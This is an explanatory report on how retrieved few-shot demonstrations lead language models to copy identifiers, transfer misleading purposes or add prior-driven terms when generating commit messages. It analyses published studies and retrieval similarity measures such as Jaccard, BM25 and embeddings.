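# How misleading examples in a prompt lead language models to hallucinated terms, and how retrieval affects this

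## Demonstrations, retrieval and unsupported terms: the background

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often put a few solved examples before a task to show the model what a good answer looks like, and software often picks those examples by their resemblance to the task. The examples usually improve the result, but one that looks like the task and differs in the part that matters may lead the model to write a name, cause or concept that nothing in the task supports. Researchers have documented this error best in commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code.

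### Next-token prediction and in-context learning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Write x for the prompt, meaning everything the model receives, and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is a product:

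P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor depends on the text to the right of the bar and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Training adjusts the weights to make the next token in a very large body of existing text more probable. This gives the model a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to outputs before taking the evidence in the prompt into account. A wrong word in the output matters because every later factor in the formula depends on it.

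In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed how much a model can do with the prompt alone. They did not change any of the 175 billion weights of their model, GPT-3, for any task. They wrote an instruction, some solved examples and a new input, and let the model continue the text. This is called in-context learning. Each solved example, an input with its output, is a demonstration, and the new input is the query. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction and a query, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several.

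Demonstrations help partly because they settle what an instruction leaves open. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which does not specify the table's columns. One finished table would show them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes few-shot demonstrations as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. However, a demonstration does not mark which parts of its output belong to the pattern. The format, tone and vocabulary should carry over to the query, but the particulars should not. The model can compare several demonstrations to identify which parts vary, which it cannot do with only one.

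### Diffs, commit messages and project vocabulary

Programmers usually keep shared code in a version control system such as Git, which records each submitted change as a commit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a commit as having two parts, a diff and a message. The diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, usually among some unchanged lines for context. The message describes the change to other developers in ordinary language. In one of their examples, the change replaces `json.toString()` with `json.encode()`, and the developer's message reads "Update API usage: JSON encode should call encode()".

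A good commit message explains what changed and why. The diff shows what changed, though sometimes scattered over many files. It often doesn't show the reason, which may be recorded only in a bug report or known only to the developer. Writing commit messages is tedious, and Wu and colleagues cite a count in which 44% of the messages from five open-source projects had quality problems. These difficulties have led to interest in having language models write them.

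Each project has its own habits for writing commit messages, but a model that sees only the diff tends to write a generic one. *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a commit from Apache Hudi, a data-management project, whose developer wrote "[HUDI-2094] Supports hive style partitioning for flink writer". The bracketed prefix follows a project convention, and "hive style partitioning" is the project's name for a certain way of arranging files. Someone who saw only the edited lines could describe the edit correctly and still miss both the prefix and the term.

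Past commits supply these conventions. A developer writing a commit message by hand might look up a similar earlier change, read its message and imitate it. *CoRaCMG* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this search and puts the old diff and its message into the prompt as a demonstration. The demonstration is meant to pass on vocabulary such as interface names, module names and abbreviations. These kinds of terms also cause errors when they belong to the old change but not the new one.

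### Choosing demonstrations by retrieval

A project may have thousands of old commits, but a prompt has room for only a few. Retrieval-based selection scores every candidate in the pool by its similarity to the query and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. Wu and colleagues then assemble the prompt from an instruction, the chosen demonstrations and the query.

They compared this with picking demonstrations at random, using GPT-3.5-Turbo on 200 commits. Retrieval raised the scores by 46.1% on average over four metrics, all of which measure how much the generated message's wording overlaps with the developer's. In the CoRaCMG experiments, which drew demonstrations only from the query's own project, a single retrieved pair raised GPT-4o's score on one such metric, BLEU, from 9.12 to 17.24.

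Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy separately from overlap in wording, by asking three people to rate the CoRaCMG messages for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average went from 3.19 without the retrieved pair to 3.16 with it, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 3.65 to 3.81. The demonstrations made the messages sound much more like the project's own but changed their accuracy far less. Both research groups set the models' temperature to 0, which means the most probable token is chosen each time, so random sampling explains little of the errors in their experiments.

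### Unsupported is not the same as false

"Hallucination" has meant several things in research on language models. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Later authors extended it to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. The same sentence can be a hallucination under one meaning but not the other. Suppose a prompt contains the line that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is factually correct but contradicts the prompt.

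Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use the older sense of hallucination for news summaries. They count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the article does not support, except for paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election". The article never gave the year, so "2016" was unsupported, although it was true. Another model wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", which was both unsupported and false. More than 90% of the material that the models added from outside the article was wrong. That proportion may well differ for models newer than these 2020 summarisers, but an unsupported term can still be either true or false.

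*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking factual truth requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. For a commit message, that evidence is the diff, so a reader can see that the message mentions something the diff does not contain without knowing the project's history.

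Demonstrations complicate the definition of hallucination because they are also part of the prompt. *HalluLens* (2025) defines one class of hallucination as output inconsistent with the "input context". If that phrase covers the whole prompt, a ticket number copied from a demonstration counts as supported. But demonstrations are evidence only of how the project writes its messages, not of what the new change does. This report therefore defines an unsupported term as a word, name or concept in the output that has no basis in the query, even if it appears in a demonstration.

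A term can also be unsupported even if it appears in the query. In an example from *CoRaCMG*, a developer added a connection setting for SQL Server to Apache Doris, a database project. CCT5, an older model trained specially on code changes, produced a message about faster writing "to postgresql databases". PostgreSQL is a different database, and it appears in the diff only in an unchanged line just above the edit. A term needs support from the relevant change, which is the part of the input that determines the correct output. In a diff, this is normally the edited lines. Whole concepts can also lack support. *HalluJudge* (2026), which covers the neighbouring task of code review, shows a generated comment that warns of an SQL injection, a kind of attack on database queries, although the diff involves no database query.

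People sometimes misjudge whether a generated text is supported by its source. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had two annotators label 268 commit messages from each of three models that had been trained for the task and received no demonstrations. The annotators found hallucinations in 14.2% to 21.6% of the messages, depending on the model. One message labelled as a hallucination reads "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". According to the paper, the change actually adds support for versions below 3. But the printed diff keeps the old file reader for those versions and adds a new one for the rest, and the developer's own message also mentions support for protocol 3, so the generated message looks close to correct. The annotators agreed only modestly on commit messages before they discussed their differences,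 so the rates are best read as estimates.

### An invented example: the retry limit

The following example is invented. A program sends requests over a network, and when a request fails it tries again, up to a fixed number of times. A developer raises that number from 3 to 5. With the function's other lines left out, the query diff is:

```
 def send_request(request):
-    retry_limit = 3
+    retry_limit = 5
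```

The retrieval software searches the project's history and returns an older commit that edited the same function. It changed the timeout, the number of seconds the program waits for a reply before it gives up:

```
 def send_request(request):
-    timeout = 10
+    timeout = 30
```

That older commit's message is "NET-412: Increase timeout to avoid dropped connections". NET-412 is the number of a ticket, an entry in the project's list of reported problems. The prompt includes the old diff and its message as the only demonstration.

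A correct output would be "Increase retry limit from 3 to 5". It copies the old message's opening verb and brevity, as the developer would want, and takes everything else from the query. The table shows three bad outputs and where their unsupported terms occur.

| Bad output | Unsupported term | In the query diff? | In the retrieved diff? | In the retrieved message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase timeout to avoid dropped connections" | timeout | No | Yes | Yes |
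| "NET-412: Increase retry limit from 3 to 5" | NET-412 | No | No | Yes |
| "Increase retry limit and add exponential backoff" | exponential backoff | No | No | No |

The message about the timeout describes the older change, so a colleague who trusted it would look for a new timeout and find none. The message with the ticket number describes the edit correctly but cites an unrelated ticket, so anyone who later searched the history for NET-412 would find the wrong commit. Xiong and colleagues found errors of both these kinds when they inspected low-scoring messages from real projects. The developer also did not add exponential backoff, which is sensible to combine with retries and means waiting longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four.

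A fourth message, "Increase retry limit to avoid dropped connections", would be harder to judge, and a busy developer might well accept it. It describes the edit correctly, and its reason may be true, since retries do help with unreliable connections. But the reason comes from the old message and appears nowhere in the query, so, like the year in the London summary, it would be unsupported whether or not it was true.

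The demonstration is an obvious possible source of "timeout" and NET-412. It cannot have supplied the words "exponential backoff", though it may have made them more likely. This leaves three questions. The first is where each bad term comes from. The second is why the software chose a commit about timeouts for a query about retries, when the project's history might have held a better match. The third is what would have prevented the error, whether a different demonstration, no demonstration, or a change in how the model uses the existing one.

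## Three sources of an unsupported term

An unsupported term in a commit message usually comes from a demonstration or from the model's prior. A demonstration can cause the error in two ways. In identifier copying, the model reproduces a name or number that belongs to the old commit, such as the ticket number NET-412 in the retry-limit example. In misleading semantic transfer, the model attributes the old commit's purpose to a query that merely resembles it, so it describes a change to the retry limit as a longer timeout. A prior-driven term, such as "exponential backoff", appears in neither the query nor any demonstration. The model produces it because training made it probable in this kind of text.

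A text search of the demonstration will find a copied ticket number. Semantic transfer is harder to spot because it may carry over an idea without the words. For example, "Wait longer for replies" describes the old timeout commit without using the word "timeout". The two errors can also overlap. "Increase timeout to avoid dropped connections" copies an identifier, because `timeout` is a variable in the old diff, but more seriously, the whole sentence describes the wrong change.

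### A test of origin

Four checks help to trace a term to its source:

1. Look for the term in the query. If the relevant change supports it, it is not an unsupported term. If it appears only in an unchanged line, as PostgreSQL did in the Apache Doris commit, the surrounding code is the likely source.
2. Look for the term in the demonstrations, in both the diffs and the messages. Look for other wordings of the same idea too.
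3. Run the model zero-shot on the same query and look for the term in the output. A single run at temperature 0 gives only one message, so it helps to draw several more at a higher temperature.
4. Compare the term's probability with and without the demonstrations.

For the fourth check, write w for the term, q for the query, D for the demonstrations and h for the part of the output that comes before the term. The shift is

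Δ(w) = log p(w | D, q, h) − log p(w | q, h)

With natural logarithms, a shift of 0 means that the demonstrations did not change the term's probability, and a shift of 2.3 means that they made it ten times as probable. If the term has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The opening h has to be the same on both sides, because otherwise the shift could come from the change in opening rather than from the demonstrations.

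The next table applies this to the retry-limit example. Its probabilities are invented, like the example itself.

| Term | Output before the term | Probability with the demonstration | Probability without it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET-412 | (none) | 0.40 | 0.0000001 | 15.2 |
| timeout | "Increase" | 0.30 | 0.003 | 4.6 |
| exponential backoff | "Increase retry limit and add" | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
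| dropped connections | "Increase retry limit to avoid" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.4 |

NET-412 is the clearest case, since a model that had never seen the old message would almost never write that number. "Timeout" is also much more probable with the demonstration, although it might appear in a few zero-shot messages, since timeouts and retries often occur together in network code. "Exponential backoff" does not appear in the demonstration and is about as probable without it, so the term comes from the model's prior.

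Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a closely related measure in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. For prompts that contain either a rule to follow or evidence to rely on, they compute the log-probability of the same response under two versions that differ only in the content of the rule or evidence, then sum the differences over the response's tokens. They alter part of the prompt instead of deleting it, which would also improve the fourth check. Deleting the timeout commit also removes the project's message format, so the resulting shift mixes the effects of subject and format. One could instead rewrite the old diff and message to be about a buffer size, keeping the ticket number and sentence structure. If "timeout" then became much less probable, the subject of the demonstration would be responsible.

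### Where the test is inconclusive

The phrase "dropped connections" appears in the demonstration, but it is also a common reason for adding retries. In the invented figures, the demonstration raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.40. Whether this changed the output depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. If "network errors" had been the most probable term without the demonstration, at 0.20, the model would have written it at temperature 0, so the demonstration changed the output. If every alternative had been below 0.10, the model would have written "dropped connections" either way. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that part of a prompt can affect a model's predictions without determining its final choice. It is sensible to attribute such a term to both sources.

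An early mistake can also produce later ones. Once the output begins with "NET-412:", as the old message did, the old message's next words become more likely. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports a related effect in three models trained to follow instructions. Replacing the first error in their answers to questions about obscure subjects halved the number of errors that followed, whether or not the replacement was true. The test of origin is therefore most informative for the first unsupported term in a message, since a later one may come from the model's own output.

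The source of an unsupported term can be hard to identify, as one Apache Hudi commit shows. The commit's main purpose was to add Hive-style partitioning, but it also renamed some options and changed some local logic. In the CAMGen paper, Xiong and colleagues gave a model the diff along with similar past commits, and it wrote "Refactor partition configuration and fix checkpoint waiting logic in stream write". When they supplied information about code dependencies instead of past commits, it wrote "Refactor partition config options and fix instant write logic". Both messages miss the main purpose, so the mixture of edits in the diff is a better explanation for that mistake than the past commits are. The words "checkpoint waiting" occur only in the message written with past commits. They could come from those commits or from the model's reading of the diff, and the published example doesn't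 show which.

### Retrieval-induced interference in CoRaCMG

The names of the two demonstration errors come from a failure analysis in the CoRaCMG paper. Xiong and colleagues examined commit messages that DeepSeek-R1, their best-performing model, had written with one retrieved commit in the prompt. They randomly sampled 220 that scored zero on at least three of four measures of overlap with the developer's wording. For each one, three reviewers examined the query diff, the developer's message, the retrieved diff and message, and the generated message. They identified the causes separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

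The researchers grouped the causes into three categories. In "assessment mismatch", the generated message was reasonable, but the developer's message was vague, less detailed or differently worded. In "source context limitations", the diff either mixed several changes or did not contain the reason for the change. In "retrieval-induced interference", the retrieved commit led the model to write something false. The researchers trace one subtype of this interference, misleading semantic transfer, to retrieved diffs that share many words or much of their structure with the query diff. In the other subtype, identifier copying, the model copies old issue numbers, variable names or class names.

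Xiong and colleagues do not report how many of the 220 messages belong to each category or subtype. They print examples of assessment mismatch but describe the interference without printing an example. Their analysis is good evidence that both errors happen with a capable model and real commits, but it does not show how often.

The sampling method also makes the analysis a poor guide to how often interference occurs. The sample size suggests that a little over 500 of the 10,000 generated messages, or about 5%, passed the filter. This assumes the researchers used the standard sample-size formula, which does reproduce the size of another sample in the same paper. To score zero on three of these measures, a message must share practically no words with the developer's. If the developer wrote "Increase retry limit from 3 to 5", the filter would exclude "NET-412: Increase retry limit from 3 to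 5". It would probably also exclude "Increase timeout to avoid dropped connections", which shares the word "Increase". The 5% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of interference. Xiong and colleagues had also removed pull-request numbers from the messages in their dataset, so the model had fewer numbers to copy than it would from a raw project history.

The reviewers also based their diagnosis on reading alone. When a bad message resembles the retrieved one, copying is the natural explanation. Copying is nearly certain if the two share a ticket number, but less certain if they share only a purpose, because the model might have misread the diff in the same way without a demonstration. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the failed messages with the zero-shot messages they had generated for the same 10,000 commits in an earlier experiment, but they do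 not report such a comparison.

### Adverse demonstrations in the study by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues reran some of their failures without demonstrations. They sampled 100 messages from each of their two best-performing models, drawing only from messages that had scored zero on every overlap measure. Two researchers read the diffs and messages to identify the cause of each low score, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

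| Cause of the low score | Cases | Share | Result of a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | 117 | 58.5% | None needed |
| Adverse demonstrations | 33 | 16.5% | All resolved without demonstrations |
| Model error | 29 | 14.5% | 23 resolved by using GPT-4 |
| Missing context | 21 | 10.5% | None, because the model needed more information |

More than half of the 200 apparent failures were acceptable messages that the scores had misjudged, usually because the developer's message said little. Adverse demonstrations were the most common cause of the 83 real failures, accounting for 33 of them, or about 40%. Of the two models, DeepSeek-V2-Chat was more susceptible to adverse demonstrations.

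Removing the demonstrations resolved all 33 cases, so the demonstrations probably contributed to them. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's impression, but Wu and colleagues do not explain what counted as resolved. They also selected the cases for their extremely low scores, and almost any change to the prompt would improve some of the worst outputs. A fairer comparison would also have replaced the adverse demonstrations with others and counted how many cases that resolved.

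The bigger difficulty is that few of these cases involve close lookalikes. Wu and colleagues define adverse demonstrations as ones with low-quality messages or with diffs that have little similarity to the query. A low-quality demonstration, such as an old commit labeled "fix bug", tends to produce another uninformative message, which may contain no unsupported term at all. A dissimilar one fails to show the model what is wanted. The timeout commit has a clear message and a diff that closely resembles the query, so a reviewer using this scheme might well have attributed the resulting error to the model. The researchers used GPT-4 to rerun the 29 cases counted as model errors but did not try them without demonstrations, so nobody knows whether misleading lookalikes caused any of them.

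The two studies therefore document different problems. Wu and colleagues provide a count and a rerun for poor or irrelevant demonstrations, while Xiong and colleagues describe the error caused by close resemblance but provide neither. Neither study has a category for prior-driven terms. Under either scheme, a message that mentioned exponential backoff might be classed as missing context or model error, along with messages that were vague or misdescribed the diff.

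### How often generated text conflicts with a code change

The best available rates come from Liu and colleagues' study of three fine-tuned models, which had been trained further on examples of the task. Besides the 268 commits described earlier, the researchers had each model comment on 264 diffs from code review, where a reviewer points out problems in a proposed change. They gave each output one label, using "unsure" when they would have needed to check facts about the project.

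| Task and model | Hallucination, any type | Inconsistent with the diff | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: CCT5 | 19.5% | 17.2% | 5.6% |
| Commit messages: Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Commit messages: Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| Code review: CCT5 | 47.0% | 26.5% | 22.0% |
| Code review: Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Code review: Qwen2.5 7B | 42.8% | 24.6% | 43.2% |

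The paper's abstract rounds the totals to 20% for commit messages and 50% for code reviews. Code review is probably harder because a reviewer has to find a problem that the diff may not make obvious, while a commit message mainly has to describe the edit.

The total for code review overstates how often the models wrote unsupported terms, because Liu and colleagues also counted comments that failed to do the task. For example, "This is a temporary fix" describes the change instead of reviewing it. Such comments made up 17.4% of Llama's comments and 15.9% of Qwen's. The total also includes internally illogical comments, which made up 14.0% of CCT5's. The gap between the two tasks is much smaller in the column for inconsistency with the diff, which is a closer measure of unsupported terms.

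The "unsure" column, by contrast, contains unsupported terms that the hallucination totals leave out. One recurring pattern in it, which Liu and colleagues call "knowledge overreach", is the use of names or claims that the diff does not show. In one comment, for example, they could not tell from the diff whether "XSS" was a header. They excluded such cases from the totals because the claims might be true. An unsupported term can be true, however, so many of these cases would count here. The researchers do not say how many there were.

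Some of their examples contain names that no demonstration could have supplied. In one, a developer added a constant called `ORDER_PATH` with the value "orderPath". CCT5 generated a comment suggesting that "orderPath" replace `orderPathKey`, a name that appears nowhere in the change. The model may have built the name from parts of the diff and programmers' common habit of ending such names in "Key". This is reasonable evidence that prior-driven terms occur in text about code. However, the models' prior includes patterns learned from fine-tuning on thousands of review comments, and a general model that works from a prompt may have learned different ones.

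These rates also don't measure how much demonstrations help or harm, since no model received any. The largest of the three models has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The figures are most useful for showing that hallucination is common even without a misleading example, which is why a study of demonstrations needs a zero-shot comparison.

### Prior-driven terms under misleading demonstrations

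A misleading demonstration might also lead a model to produce an unsupported term that the demonstration does not contain. There is little direct evidence for this. The closest is a question-answering experiment in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first selected questions that a model could reliably answer. After seeing three correctly answered examples, the model had to give the right answer in all six attempts, one using the most probable tokens and five with some randomness. The researchers then put three falsely answered examples, drawn at random from a list of 20, before each of these questions. One example on the list gives helium as the element with the symbol H.

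Given the false demonstrations, the models wrongly answered 10.6% to 23.5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, depending on the model and question set. Some of these wrong answers do not appear in any of the 20 false demonstrations. Llama 3.1 had correctly named Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of united Germany in 1990, but answered "John F. Kennedy" after the false demonstrations. Gemma 2 changed its answer for Solomon's mother from Bathsheba to Mary, and Mistral changed its answer for the color of the stars on the American flag from white to red.

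The test of origin does not fully account for these answers. "John F. Kennedy" is not in the query or the demonstrations, and the model did not write it without the false examples, so the first three checks find no source. Only a comparison of probabilities could show that the demonstrations made the name more likely. The name still counts as a prior-driven term because the model must have learned it in training, but the demonstrations appear to have triggered it. One of the 20 false examples gives Abraham Lincoln as the first American president. If it was among the three that preceded the question about Germany, it may have made another president's name more probable, but the paper does not say which three the model saw.

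False demonstrations cause only some of the wrong answers. In another condition, Simhi and colleagues asked for factual answers in varied wordings and gave one demonstration, with no deliberate errors in the prompt. The models still got between 4.0% and 11.9% of the known questions wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, Llama's error rate was 11.9% in this condition and 15.7% with false demonstrations, while Gemma's rose from 8.2% to 23.5%. The effect therefore varies greatly between models, and part of it comes simply from changing the prompt.

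A false demonstration also differs from a misleading commit. After three wrong answers in a row, the models may have picked up a pattern of giving wrong answers of the right general type. The timeout commit, by contrast, describes its own change accurately and misleads only because it resembles the query. Simhi and colleagues do not count how many wrong answers repeated a demonstration's answer and how many were new. Their experiment shows that false demonstrations can lead models to produce terms that do not appear in those demonstrations, but it does not show whether, or how often, accurate examples that resemble the query do the same.

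It also helps to know whether the correct answer was available to the model. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separates errors caused by missing knowledge from errors a model makes even though it has the knowledge. It tests this division with steering, which changes a model's internal activations to push it towards a certain kind of output. Steering should help only if the model already has the right answer. It reduced errors made despite having the knowledge by as much as 22%, and errors from missing knowledge by less than 8%. For a commit message, the correct answer is available if the diff contains the information the message needs. The diff contains the new retry limit, so a model that gives the wrong setting has failed to use available evidence. But the diff contains no reason for the change, so any specific reason the model gives is likely to come from a demonstration or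 the prior.

Some evidence suggests that errors taken from the prompt and errors of recall depend on different parts of a model. *From Architecture to Output* compares five pairs of models, matched in size and training data. Each pair has a Pythia model, which uses attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw information directly from earlier tokens, and a Mamba model, which does not. The Mamba models adopted misleading information from the prompt less often at every size where the comparison was meaningful, but they failed just as often when recalling facts unaided. This supports treating copied and prior-driven terms as separate problems, even though a case like the Kennedy answer seems to involve both.

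## How retrieval selects a misleading example

A model can copy a ticket number or a purpose from an old commit only if the retrieval software has put that commit in the prompt. The software chooses the k best matches before the model runs, usually with a formula that compares the text of the new diff with that of each old one.

This procedure has no minimum score, so it returns k demonstrations even if nothing in the pool is much like the query. It also compares only the diffs, because the query has no message yet. It therefore cannot check whether an old message would suit the query, and relies on the assumption that similar diffs need similar messages.

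The pool may also be small. Xiong and colleagues drew their 10,000 commits from 50 projects, and CoRaCMG searches only the query's own project, so each query has about 200 candidates on average. The queries come from the same collection, so if the best candidate's diff is identical to the query, the software takes the next best.

### Three measures of similarity

The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap. Write T(q) for the set of distinct tokens in the query diff and T(d) for the set in a candidate diff. The score is the number of tokens the two sets share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

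J(q, d) = |T(q) ∩ T(d)| / |T(q) ∪ T(d)|

The score runs from 0 for no shared tokens to 1 for identical sets. Every token counts equally, whether it is the name of the edited setting or a bracket. The formula doesn't account for token order or for whether a line was edited, so two edits with opposite effects, such as adding a check and removing it, can get a perfect score.

BM25, a standard formula from search engines, gives more weight to rare tokens:

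BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

The sum runs over the tokens t of the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the candidate d, |d| is the candidate's length, and L is the average length in the pool. N is the number of diffs in the pool, and n(t) is the number that contain t. The constant k₁, often about 1.5, controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b, often about 0.75, controls how much the formula penalises long candidates.

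BM25 gives rare tokens more weight, whether or not they are important to the change. If "retry" occurs in 50 of 1,000 old diffs and "socket" in only 5, their IDF weights are 3.0 and 5.2. When each occurs once in a candidate, the match on "socket" adds more to the score, even if the word appears only in an unchanged line. BM25 also counts only exact matches, so "attempts" does not match "retry" despite their similar meanings.

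Embeddings can recognise such resemblances. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. If v_q and v_d are the vectors of the two diffs, their cosine similarity is

cos(q, d) = (v_q · v_d) / (‖v_q‖ ‖v_d‖)

A single vector has to represent the whole diff, including its unchanged lines, so a small edit in a long diff can easily have little influence on the vector. Suppose each vector has a part of length 3 for the surrounding code and a part of length 1 for the edit, at right angles to each other. Two unrelated edits in the same surroundings then have a similarity of 0.9, while the same edit in two unrelated places has a similarity of only 0.1. Real embeddings do not separate the edit from its surroundings this neatly.

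Some embedding models also cannot process all of a long diff. CodeBERT, one of two models that Xiong and colleagues tested, accepts at most 512 tokens, while the median diff in their full dataset has 769. The other model, from Jina AI, accepts 8,192.

Unfamiliar names can also make similarity-based selection less reliable. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this method becomes no better than random selection when meaningless strings replace the factual words in a task, because the features it matches on no longer carry information. A project's private code names are a milder case, since an embedding model that wasn't trained on them has little information about which ones are related.

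### Scoring the retry-limit example

A calculation with Jaccard overlap shows how retrieval could select the timeout commit. Suppose the project's history also contains a commit that raised the retry limit from 2 to 4 in another module, which downloads files. Its message is "Increase retry limit for downloads". This commit would be a better demonstration because it makes the same kind of change as the query.

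Suppose also that the software splits names at underscores and ignores numbers, which leaves 20 distinct tokens in each diff, including the lines left out earlier. All the counts here are invented.

| Candidate | Tokens shared with the query | Tokens in either diff | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout change in the same function | 18 | 20 + 20 − 18 = 22 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| Retry change in the download module | 8 | 20 + 20 − 8 = 32 | 8/32 = 0.25 |

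The query differs from the timeout diff in only two of its tokens, "retry" and "limit". A correct message needs both words, but they make up only 2 of the 22 tokens in the calculation. The download diff contains both words but ranks lower because most of the code around its edit is different.

The unchanged lines decide the ranking in this example, which would reverse if the software compared only the edited lines. The query's edited lines contain "retry" and "limit", while the timeout commit's contain "timeout", so their overlap is 0. The download commit would score 1.

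Restricting the search to one project would not help, since both old commits belong to the same project. A larger k might also bring the download commit into the prompt, but other old changes to `send_request` would probably rank above it. The prompt would then contain several descriptions of changes the developer did not make.

### Why developers of these tools still use similarity

Retrieval still works much better than random choice on the usual metrics. Wu and colleagues compared the two using 16 demonstrations per query and found that BLEU was 39.7% higher on average with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones.

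| Selection method | Average BLEU, most similar first | Average BLEU, most similar last |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 19.26 | 19.26 |
| BM25 | 18.02 | 18.23 |
| Embeddings | 18.69 | 18.88 |
| Random, in random order | 13.40 | 13.40 |

The three similarity measures did not differ significantly, and neither did the two demonstration orders. The benefit varied by programming language. With Jaccard overlap and the most similar demonstration last, BLEU rose from 13.80 to 22.44 for Java but only from 13.81 to 17.14 for Python.

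Choosing similar demonstrations also helps in related programming tasks. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on fixing bugs in short pieces of code. Codex reproduced the developer's repair exactly in 9.95% of cases with four random demonstrations, and in 30.45% with four chosen by BM25. On most measures, BM25 did as well as or better than more elaborate embedding methods.

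Gao and colleagues report that the order of demonstrations matters and that putting the most similar one last usually works best. However, most of this effect occurs when demonstrations are not chosen for their similarity. When Codex summarized code using random demonstrations, average BLEU ranged from 19.78 to 21.04 depending on the order. With demonstrations retrieved by BM25, it ranged only from 22.13 to 22.35, which agrees with the result for commit messages.

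Wu and colleagues also varied the number of randomly chosen demonstrations from 0 to 128. Scores peaked at 16, where BLEU was 16.1% higher than with none, and fell substantially by 128. They suggest that too many demonstrations add noise and redundancy. The drop may also have occurred because they shortened the demonstrations to fit the model's input limit. They divided the limit by the number of demonstrations plus one, so at 128, each got only 127 tokens, even in a version of GPT-3.5 that accepts 16,385.

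Gao and colleagues attribute a similar fall in bug-fixing scores to this kind of shortening. Scores dropped when the number of demonstrations rose from 32 to 64, where more than 80% had lost part of their text. In a task with much shorter examples, where nothing had to be cut, scores levelled off. The decline at 128 is therefore weak evidence that large numbers of complete demonstrations do harm. It is also weak evidence about retrieved demonstrations, since random ones are rarely close lookalikes.

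In CoRaCMG, most of the benefit came from the first retrieved commit, which added about eight BLEU points in the main experiment. Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with one to five retrieved commits on a sample of 1,000 queries. BLEU rose from 18.76 with one commit to 21.52 with five, but levelled off after three.

They also tested whether to rely more on BM25 or on embeddings. Their software puts the two scores on a common scale and adds them with chosen weights. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's BLEU on 1,000 commits, each with one retrieved demonstration.

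| Weight of BM25 : embedding | BLEU with CodeBERT embeddings | BLEU with Jina embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 17.63 | 17.43 |
| 7 : 3 | 17.42 | 17.37 |
| 5 : 5 | 17.44 | 17.57 |
| 3 : 7 | 17.68 | 17.33 |
| 0 : 10 | 16.92 | 17.43 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that a mixture is mostly better than either measure alone, and they chose equal weights with the Jina model. The table gives little support for this. At 10:0 the embeddings have no influence, so both columns should show the same score, but they differ by 0.20. Unless something else changed between the runs, differences of about that size are noise. Only CodeBERT without BM25 is clearly worse than the rest.

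Selecting examples by similarity is also fast, because software can compute the embeddings of old diffs once and store them. Each new query then needs only one more embedding and a set of quick comparisons. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, reduced the time further by filtering the pool of examples. Their system, ERICommiter, removes commits with short messages, then uses a trained classifier to keep messages that explain both what changed and why. This cut the average retrieval time from 11.3 seconds to 0.8 with embeddings, and from 594 seconds to 36 with BM25, which their software recalculated for every candidate. The filter removed some of the closest matches, but scores stayed similar.

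Xue and colleagues compared retrieval with using one fixed demonstration for every query, which helps to separate the benefit of similarity from the benefit of having any example. When they used BM25 to pick one commit from the filtered pool instead, GPT-3.5's BLEU on Java commits rose only slightly, from 28.27 to 30.40, while Gemini's more than doubled, from 11.24 to 23.76.

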